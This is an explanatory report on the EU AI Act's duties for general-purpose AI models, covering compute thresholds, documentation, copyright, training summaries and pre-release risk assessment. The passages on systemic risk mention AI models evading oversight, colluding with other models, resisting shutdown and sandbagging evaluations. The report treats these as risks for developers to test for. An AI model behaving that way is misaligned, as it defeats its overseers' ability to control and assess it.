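# The EU AI Act's rules for advanced AI models before release, and public trust as a reason for regulation

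## What is the AI Act, and which models does it treat as advanced?

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses of AI, sets conditions on others, and places separate duties on companies that develop large models such as OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models. These companies must document their models. Developers of the most capable models must also test and secure them, assess their risks and report on them, and much of that work takes place before release in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the companies and has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

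Besides preventing harm, the Act aims to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, as its first article states. The European Commission's public overview page, *AI Act*, begins its explanation of why Europe needs such rules with the claim that the Act lets Europeans trust what AI has to offer. That claim is about people as well as AI systems, so it needs its own evidence.

The AI Act is an EU regulation, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, on a proposal from the Commission. A regulation binds companies in all 27 EU countries without any national parliament having to pass its own version. A directive, the other common kind of EU law, sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law to meet it. The AI Act also binds companies outside the EU once they put a system or a model on the EU market, so a developer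 in California or Hangzhou has the same duties as one in Paris.

### A product-safety law with a chapter on models

The Act takes many of its procedures and terms from EU law on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. That law states what a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out the technical detail. The manufacturer shows through a "conformity assessment" that its product meets the requirements, sometimes with the help of an outside inspection body, then puts a CE mark on it and sells it across the EU. National market surveillance authorities monitor products on sale and can order a recall. The AI Act uses all these terms, with definitions adapted to AI, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the current text.

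The Act regulates AI systems, roughly the finished products, according to risk, and the European Commission distinguishes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring. The second covers high-risk uses, such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan or guiding a surgical robot, which are subject to the full product-safety rules. The third mostly requires disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most systems fall into the fourth level, where there is little or no risk and there are few or no requirements.

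Sorting AI by risk depends on knowing what it is for. The maker of a hiring tool can state the tool's purpose, and the law can attach conditions to that purpose. A large language model has no single purpose. The same model can be used in a hiring tool, a homework helper and a customer-service bot, and the company that trained it may not know about many of these uses. The Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI only by risk level. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the law's timetable. The note describes the final Act as regulating systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities.

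The chapter on models keeps only part of the product-safety system. Duties are still tied to the moment a product reaches the market, and a provider that follows an official European standard will still be presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. But a model gets no CE mark and goes through no conformity assessment. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models in place of national authorities. Until a standard exists, providers may use the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 document in three chapters, to show that they meet their duties.

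### Provider, placing on the market, systemic risk

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. The definition applies regardless of how the developer releases the model, but it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

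A provider is the person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. Both definitions apply whether or not the provider charges money, so a free chatbot counts.

In July 2025, about two weeks before the duties for models began, the Commission published its reading of these terms in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with authority. They do show how the Commission intends to enforce it. If company A pays company B to train a model and then releases it, A is the provider. If A uploads its model to a repository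 that C runs, A is again the provider and C is not. Release can take the form of a download, a cloud service, a phone app or an API (an interface through which other companies' software calls the model). The Commission even counts one case without a public launch, where a company uses a model in internal processes that are essential to a service it offers others or that affect the rights of people in the EU.

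If a developer supplies its model to a customer outside the EU, and the customer builds a product on it and launches that product in Europe, the Commission treats the developer as the model's provider in the EU unless the developer had clearly ruled out the European market. If it had, the customer becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

The Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that companies build on the models.

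### Counting operations

A company planning a training run needs a numerical threshold, which none of these definitions gives. The threshold is based on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. Each is a single arithmetical step, such as one multiplication.

Two thresholds for the amount of computation used to train a model help determine how it is classified. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, is in the European Commission's guidelines, not in the Act. A model above it that can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text is probably a general-purpose model. This is only an indicator. A model that uses 10^24 FLOP to learn to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, because transcribing is all it does, while a broadly competent model below the threshold still is. The upper threshold, 10^25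 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations), is in Article 51 of the Act. The law presumes that a model above it has high-impact capabilities, which puts it in the systemic-risk category.

For a standard language model the estimate takes one line:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token.

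Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is more than three times the upper line. Now take a small model, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

This is just below the lower threshold of 10^23, so the indicator suggests that the small model is not a general-purpose model. But the Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, and a figure 30 per cent higher would put the small model above the threshold. The large model would stay far above 10^25 even with a 30 per cent error in either direction.

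Providers may also calculate training compute from the hardware they use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reach. For example, 16,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP if they ran at 40 per cent of that peak for 65 days, the same as the large model above. They would pass 10^25 FLOP after about 18 days.

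The European Commission had to make some choices about what counts toward the total. For the upper threshold, a provider adds up the compute for everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating artificial training data that the provider keeps private. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety testing, failed experiments, and artificial data that anyone can download. It may also leave out the compute that went into a larger "parent" model when it trains a smaller one to imitate the parent, a technique called distillation.

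### Getting into the category, and out of it

Under Article 51, a model can enter the systemic-risk category in two ways. It enters automatically if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Otherwise the Commission can designate it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of experts that advises the Commission. The Commission uses criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to decide whether the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. These criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output the model handles, as the law firm Paul Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*. A model below the 10^25 threshold can therefore still be designated.

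A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will meet the threshold, which can be long before the model does. Companies allocate computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts and to notify it based on that estimate. With the 16,000 chips above, the notice would be due before the run had reached 10^25 operations. The provider must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the total, because all later training by the same company counts towards the same model.

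A provider can contest the classification, but it must send its arguments with the notification. The argument most likely to succeed is that the model, despite its compute, does not match the most advanced models. The provider bears the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is still under way, and ideally details of the model's architecture, data and training methods. The Commission will not accept the argument that good safeguards have removed the risk, because in its view a model with safeguards still poses the risks they are there to control.

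The duties continue while the Commission decides. If it accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end on the day it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. If it refuses, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The provider of a model that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. A provider that fails to notify the Commission when required risks a designation and a fine. Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is public and up to date, with allowance for trade secrets.

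### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. If each of them became a provider, the Act would apply to thousands of firms that have made only small changes. The European Commission therefore treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It again uses compute as the indicator, and the modification must use more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

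For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train it on another five trillion tokens. Hardly anyone does that to another company's model, and the Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the test at present. A company whose modification meets the test has to document only its own changes. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

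If the modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the bar is a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model. For our large model, that is little more than a quarter of the usual bar, so a modifier has some reason to find out how much compute the original took.

A fixed number would have treated large and small models unequally, because training on the same amount of data takes more compute on a large model. The fraction is less convincing as a measure of changed risk. A modification that strips out a model's safeguards need not take much compute, and one that used a hundredth of the original compute would be far below the indicator. The Commission could still apply the underlying test of significant change, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

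### How well does compute stand in for risk?

Compute is easy to measure, but it is only an indirect indicator of how much harm a model could do. More compute usually makes a model more capable, and a more capable model can usually do more harm, but neither link is reliable. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. How dangerous a model is depends not only on its capabilities but also on who can use it, for what, and with which safeguards.

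The training compute threshold can miss capable models and include less capable ones. Distillation is the clearest way for a capable model to stay below it, because a small model can learn much of what a larger one knows without the larger model's training compute being counted. As chips get cheaper, a fixed threshold also covers more models, including some well behind the most advanced. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. At the end of July 2026, the amended text of the Act still set the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

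The compute threshold has two decent defences. First, a company can calculate its compute before training but can measure a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and a law that requires early notice needs a measure that is available early. Second, the threshold creates only a presumption. A provider can rebut that presumption for a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate a model below it, and Article 51 requires the Commission to adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks when technology makes that necessary.

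All of this depends on the Commission using its powers. It had made a review of the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but set aside work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which drew on an internal note seen by the news service MLex. If the Commission keeps to that order, it will probably relieve models that the threshold covers unnecessarily before it improves the criteria for models that the threshold misses.

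The other complaint is that "systemic risk" is vague and its definition nearly circular. The Act defines systemic risk as risk specific to high-impact capabilities, and defines those as the capabilities of the most advanced models. Words like "significant" and "society as a whole" do not narrow it much. The term also doesn't refer to a fixed level of danger, because the European Commission expects the threshold to change as capabilities grow and judges a contested model against its rivals at the time of notification. Two identical models could therefore be classified differently if their providers notified the Commission a year apart, even though both could do the same harm.

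The vague drafting is defensible because nobody in 2024 could have listed the dangers of models that did not yet exist, and a closed list would have become outdated faster than the compute threshold has. A provider can usually tell whether it is covered by checking its model's training compute, so the vagueness matters more afterwards, when the provider has to decide which risks to assess and how far to reduce them. The Act gives little guidance on those decisions, so much depends on a voluntary Code of Practice.

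### The dates, and the 2026 amendment

The rules for models arrived in stages:

- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.
- 2 August 2025: the duties for general-purpose models begin to apply.
- 2 August 2026: the Commission can enforce those duties.
- 2 August 2027: models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 must comply.

The third of these dates held, as Euronews reported that day in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The last is more lenient than it appears, because the European Commission regards a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through every later update by its own developer. On that reading, a model that reached the market in July 2025 keeps its 2027 deadline even if its developer has kept improving it. The Commission also doesn't require providers to retrain these older models where they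 cannot undo past actions, though they have to disclose and justify such gaps.

The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and a year later to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect in the last week of July 2026. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The lawmakers' reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

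The amendment did not change the dates above for models or Articles 51 to 55, which contain the classification rules and the duties. In the chapter on models, it changed only Article 56, on codes of practice. The Commission can no longer formally approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. It now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. The lawmakers saw no need for formal approval because following a code, unlike following a standard, creates no legal presumption that a provider complies.

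Some changes elsewhere in the Act do affect companies that develop models. The new Article 4a allows them, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias. The amended Article 25 requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access the provider will need. The AI Office alone now oversees most AI systems whose developer, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. A company that runs a chatbot on its own model will therefore usually answer to the AI Office for both the chatbot and the model.

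## What must a developer document before releasing a model?

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which shows the law as amended in July 2026, lists four basic items that every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare: technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the training content. Article 54 also requires providers based outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Providers need the copyright policy in place by the start of the main training run and everything else by the time the model reaches the EU market.

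The developer has to publish only the training summary. The Act doesn't give journalists, researchers or ordinary users a right to see the rest of the documentation.

### One form for three kinds of reader

Annex XI of the Act sets out what documentation for the authorities must contain at a minimum. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* page, this includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing resources and energy use. Providers of models with systemic risk must also document their test methods and results, any adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and, where relevant, the architecture of the wider system.

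Annex XII lists what a developer must document for "downstream" companies, which build the model into their own products. These companies need to understand what the model can and can't do, partly because they may have duties under the Act too. The list on the European Commission's *Annex XII* page overlaps heavily with Annex XI but adds practical details, such as how the model works with outside software and how much text it can take in at once.

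The Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) combines both annexes in a Model Documentation Form. Signatories may use the form or record the same information in another way. Tick-boxes for each field show whether the answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies.

| Part of the form | What the AI Office can request | What downstream companies receive |
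|---|---|---|
| Identity and release | Provider, model name, release dates, any earlier model it modifies, proof of authenticity | The same, without the proof of authenticity |
| Distribution and licence | Channels, level of access, the licence, extra assets such as code or data | Channels open to them, type of licence, extra assets |
| Architecture and size | General description, number of parameters to two significant figures | General description, a size band such as 15 to 50 billion parameters |
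| Uses | Acceptable use policy, intended uses, suitable or unsuitable kinds of product | The same, plus the hardware, software and tools they need |
| Training process | Main stages, key design choices and the reasons for them | Nothing |
| Data | Types, sources, selection, amount, main characteristics, cleaning, checks for illegal content and bias | Types, sources and cleaning methods |
| Compute | Training time, chip-days, number of operations | Nothing |
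| Energy | Megawatt-hours used in training, computation needed for a sample task | Nothing |

National authorities can obtain most of the information the AI Office can, but with less precise figures. For the 400-billion-parameter model in the previous section, the AI Office could learn that training took 3.6 × 10^25 operations. A national authority would get only the order of magnitude, 10^25, and a downstream company would get no figure.

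Authorities receive the form only on request. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for the items it strictly needs. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, mainly when checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another's model. A provider can therefore release a model in the EU before any official has read its documentation. Anyone who obtains the information must keep it confidential.

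The provider should give downstream companies their share of the documentation without waiting for a request. If they need more information to understand the model or meet their own duties, a signatory has to answer within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. It may withhold trade secrets. A company that thinks a provider has broken these rules can report it through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened two days before enforcement began.

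The form is short. The recommended lengths for its descriptive answers add up to about 3,000 words, including 20 for the architecture and 400 for the training process. Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the results of the model's evaluation, but the form has no field for them. Annex XI specifies evaluation results only for models with systemic risk, and signatories report those under the Safety and Security chapter. For any other model, a provider could complete every field without recording any test scores.

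Signatories must update the documentation when the facts change, including when they release a new version of the same model, and keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model reached the market. The Code only encourages them to consider publishing any of it.

Providers that haven't signed the code of practice still have the legal duties but must show another way of meeting them. Elon Musk's xAI must do this for transparency and copyright because it signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

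### The representative in the EU

A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, by written mandate, before putting its model on the EU market. Under Article 54, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other duties. The representative also keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years and deals with the AI Office, which can contact the representative instead of the provider.

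If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This may not happen often, since the provider chooses the representative and presumably pays it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler writes that the requests showed the Office expected providers to have drafted their documentation and appointed a representative by then. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm acts as a representative for such providers, so the firm has a commercial interest in this claim.

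### The copyright policy

EU copyright law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections) unless the rightsholder has opted out. A provider's copyright policy must cover how the provider complies with EU copyright law and, in particular, how it finds and respects opt-outs. The European Commission's guidelines allow one policy for all of a provider's models, but the provider must keep applying it for as long as each model is in development or use.

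The Code's Copyright chapter has five measures. Signatories write a copyright policy and make someone responsible for it. NEMO's summary for museums, *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission*, explains that their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone. In the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Copyright* (2025), signatories also promise not to get around paywalls or crawl websites that European courts or public authorities recognise as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. The other two measures, listed in IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025), are to reduce the risk that the model produces infringing output and to set up a contact point for complaints.

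Some of these promises became firmer during drafting. Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright chapter of the GPAI code* points out that the commitment to skip piracy sites, which once required only "best" or "reasonable" efforts, is now absolute. The requirements for the policy itself are looser. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* describes it as an internal document whose contents the Code barely prescribes, and the Code only encourages signatories to publish a summary.

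Cultural organisations dislike the piracy clause. In *Final AI Code of Practice published*, Culture Action Europe objects that the words "commercial scale" seem to excuse piracy that makes no money, and asks whether the clause will cover only sites on the list the Commission has promised. The worry is reasonable, since the clause doesn't cover a new pirate site until a court or authority has recognised it as one. But copyright law still applies, so copying from such a site can be illegal even when it doesn't breach the Code.

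### The public summary of training content

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers must use the Commission's template for the summary, even if they reject the Code. They must publish the summary on their websites and wherever they publicly distribute the model, by the day the model reaches the EU market. If they train the model on further data that changes the answers in the summary, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

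The summary covers every stage of training, and the level of detail depends on where the data came from. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets these requirements:

- **Overall size:** one of three broad ranges for each type of data. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.
- **Public datasets:** a name and link for each "large" one, meaning more than 3 per cent of all the public data of that type used in training. A general description is enough for the rest.
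- **Licensed data:** whether the provider bought licences from rightsholders, and for which types of data. It need not name the sellers.
- **Other private datasets:** names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description.
- **Scraped websites:** the crawlers' names and behaviour, the collection dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10 per cent of domain names by amount of content.
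- **User data:** whether the provider trained on people's conversations with its model or on data from its other services, with a general description of those services.
- **Synthetic data:** the names of any models on the market that generated training data, and some information about other models used for this.

The provider also describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. It doesn't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works.

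A large company that scrapes 200,000 domains must name the 20,000 that supplied the most content. A small or medium-sized company must name only the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower, so for the same crawl it would name 1,000. The named sites probably supply far more of the text than their number suggests. The sites left out are the small ones, such as a photographer's portfolio or a local newspaper.

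The threshold for public datasets can also leave a lot of data unnamed. If a provider uses 10 trillion tokens of public text, a dataset counts as large only if it exceeds 300 billion tokens. A collection of two million books, at 125,000 tokens each, would come to 250 billion tokens, so the provider could describe it without naming it.

### Is the summary too coarse?

Six days after the template for the training-data summary came out, a coalition of authors, performers, publishers and producers rejected it, along with the Code and the guidelines, in the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), published by IFPI, which represents the recording industry. The version published by European Visual Artists (2025) calls the package "a missed opportunity to provide meaningful protection". An earlier coalition statement, STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*, treats the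 summary as one of the Act's tools for enforcing their rights, which rightsholders can hardly do without knowing whether a company used their work.

Open Future (2024), a European think tank, proposed a more detailed template that would have providers list every dataset they used and the total size of the training data.

Developers argue that how they choose and process training data is a trade secret. A rival that knew exactly which sources a company used, in what proportions and after what filtering, could copy expensive work. The European Commission accepted much of this argument. It says it varied the level of detail to protect trade secrets, and asked for specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights. For instance, it asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders already know about their own deals.

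Both sides can cite Recital 107, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. It says that the summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, but also that it should be "generally comprehensive" rather than "technically detailed", with due account for trade secrets. So the Commission could not have demanded a list of every work without stretching the text's meaning, but it could have asked for more domains or a lower threshold for datasets.

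The trade-secret argument is strong for the mix of sources and the filtering methods. It is much weaker when a website's owner wants to know whether a company trained on that site, because a yes or no reveals almost nothing about how the company built its model, though thousands of such answers combined might reveal more. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that providers answer these questions about domains missing from the list. The AI Office won't check whether a model used a particular work. A large publisher will probably find its domain in the summary, while a freelance illustrator may learn nothing. The reasoning about licensed data has a similar weakness, since an author may not know that a publisher or aggregator signed the deal.

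### The exemption for open-source models

Some developers publish their model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. If such a model qualifies as free and open-source, its provider doesn't have to prepare documentation for the authorities, give information to downstream companies or appoint an EU representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that an open release already shows people the model and how to use it, and helps research and innovation. But it doesn't necessarily reveal what the model learned from or whether the developer respected copyright.

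To qualify for the open-source exemption, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute it. The provider must also publish the weights, the architecture and usage information, including the model's capabilities and limitations. A ban on commercial use disqualifies the model, and so does a clause that requires large companies to get a separate licence once they pass a certain number of users. The licence may require credit to the original developer and include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

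The provider also can't charge for the model, offer it only on its own ad-supported site, or require personal data for access unless the data is used strictly for security. It may sell optional support or a premium version as long as the model itself stays free.

The open-source exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The guidelines state only that an open licence is not sufficient to excuse their providers, but a likely reason is that weights and a description of the architecture don't show how the developer tested the model for dangerous capabilities or what it found. The extra part of Annex XI covers this information. Openness may make early documentation more important, because a developer can't take back weights that other people have already downloaded.

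### A worked example

Take a Canadian company, small enough to count as a medium-sized enterprise, that trains a language model with 30 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.2 × 10^13) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is well above the 10^23 FLOP indicator for general-purpose models and well below the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk. The company publishes the weights, architecture and usage information free of charge in a public repository. Its other obligations depend on the licence.

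| Paper | Free and open-source licence | Licence that bars commercial use |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | May skip | Must produce |
| Information for downstream companies (Annex XII) | May skip | Must produce |
| Copyright policy | Must produce | Must produce |
| Public training summary | Must produce | Must produce |
| Mandate for an EU representative | May skip | Must produce |

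If the company releases the model under an open licence, it publishes the training summary on its website and on the repository page, naming at most 1,000 scraped domains. It doesn't have to publish its copyright policy, but it must still track its training compute.

Under the non-commercial licence, the company must prepare three more documents, but it doesn't have to publish any of them. People outside the company and its customers could read the same training summary as before, plus whatever the company chose to post with the weights.

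Further training could also end the exemption. The company would have to train this model on about 44 trillion more tokens to pass 10^25 operations. It would then have to prepare every document in the table, even under the open licence, and carry out the tests and risk assessments that the Act requires for models with systemic risk.

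## What must the most capable models go through before release?

A provider whose model falls into the systemic-risk category has four duties on top of the documentation and copyright rules. Article 55 of the Act, which appears with its recitals in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires the provider to:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing;
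- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, release or use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

Article 55 sets no pass mark for these steps and doesn't specify that evaluation must come before release. That timing comes from Recital 114, which calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't create a duty by itself. Still, Article 55 covers risks that stem from placing a model on the market, and a provider that released a model before testing it would struggle to show that it had assessed those risks.

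*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out the four duties in detail as ten commitments, with appendices on risks, testing and security. A signatory must complete a full risk assessment before the model reaches the market. The signatory identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

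### The company's Framework

A signatory starts with its Safety and Security Framework, which sets out the company's general approach to assessing and reducing systemic risks, who is responsible, and how the company will revise the document. The Framework defines the levels of risk that affect the company's decisions and the safeguards each level requires. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. It must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to go ahead.

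The Framework also sets trigger points for quicker, often automated tests throughout a model's life. A company can tie these to time, training compute, stages of development or the number of people with access. For the 400-billion-parameter model that needs 3.6 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 chips, a quick test after every 5 × 10^24 operations would mean seven tests during training, about one every nine days. These tests don't have to meet the standards for the full assessment, but their results can show that the company needs to examine the model more closely.

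The company also has to decide who is responsible for the risks. Samwald and colleagues describe one arrangement they consider sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management, and the executives who run research or products manage the risks their work creates. Another executive, who has no responsibility for research or products, supports and monitors them, while an audit function checks the process. All of them need enough staff, money, information and computing power.

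### Finding the risks

Every signatory must assess four risks, which the first appendix names:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance because the model makes such weapons much easier to develop or obtain;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance through the automated discovery of software flaws;
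- harmful manipulation, where someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The company then has to search for any other risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk. The appendix gives examples such as major accidents, damage to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to animals. The company considers what the model can do, such as evading human oversight or automating AI research. It also considers the model's tendencies, such as making things up or colluding with other models, and its circumstances, such as what tools it can use and how many people use it.

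A serious harm can still fall outside the process, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that discrimination isn't one of the four named risks. They cite research in which language models that screened job applications disadvantaged candidates because of gender or race. Much weaker models can do that too, so a model's developer could argue that the risk isn't systemic and leave it to the firms that build hiring tools. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the developer may be best placed to fix it.

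For each risk it identifies, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. In a cyberattack scenario, a criminal group with modest skills might use the model to find a flaw in hospital software and write ransomware that exploits it. Testers would then check whether the model can find and exploit such flaws, and how much it helps people who couldn't do so alone.

### Testing the model and estimating the risk

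To help design its tests, the company first gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, from sources such as scientific papers, incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts. Samwald and colleagues suggest question sets, realistic tasks, adversarial testing and "human uplift" studies, which compare how well people do with and without the model's help. Some of the testing must be open-ended, because a fixed set of questions can't reveal abilities that nobody thought to ask about.

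The hardest part of testing may be getting a model to show what it can do. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons could score zero on a chemistry test even if it has the information to answer most of the questions. Someone who later removed its safeguards would then have a far more capable model than the test suggested. Testers therefore need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must draw out its abilities with at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario being tested would, and give it tools like those it will have in real use. They also have to reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming on a test.

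The testers need expertise in both evaluation and the risk in question, which a doctorate or three years of relevant work indicates. They also need computing power, engineers and enough time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators usually have to take part. The company must also test how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them.

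The company uses the scenarios and test results to work out how harm could occur and to estimate its probability and severity. It is largely free to choose how to express these estimates. For example, it could put the yearly chance of a major cyberattack that depends on the model at 1 to 3 per cent and the damage at €200 million to €1 billion, which gives an expected damage of €2 million to €30 million a year. It could also just write "probability: unlikely, impact: high". Two companies that choose those words might mean very different numbers, which makes their reports hard to compare. But a precise figure for something that has never happened may be little more than a guess.

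### Is the risk acceptable?

For each of the four named risks, the company must define measurable "risk tiers" based mainly on the model's capabilities. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so the company decides in advance what would count as a more dangerous model. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. It must then explain how it uses the tiers to make a decision and why that decision keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

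The company must also leave a safety margin in case its testers missed some of the model's abilities, the model improves after the tests, or somebody defeats the safeguards.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company tests its model on 100 simulated break-ins to computer networks, and the model succeeds in 42. The company's Framework starts the second cyber tier at 50 successes. Earlier tests underestimated the company's models by about ten successes, so it adds a margin of ten, counts the result as 52, and treats the model as having reached the second tier. The Framework then requires the company to monitor accounts for signs of hacking, give fuller access only to vetted security researchers, and train the model to refuse help with attacks.

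These safeguards don't make the model less capable, so it stays in the second tier, but they may make the risk at that tier acceptable. The company tests whether they withstand attacks. It may decide to release the model if ordinary users can't get past the safeguards, but it can't release the model if a well-known trick gets past them.

A signatory may further develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it doesn't, or can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first take measures to reduce them. Depending on the case, it must hold the model back, restrict access, or withdraw or recall a model that has already been released. It must also add safeguards, then identify and analyse the risks again and make a new decision.

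The company decides whether to release the model. It must send documents to the AI Office, but it doesn't need the Office's approval.

### Safeguards and security

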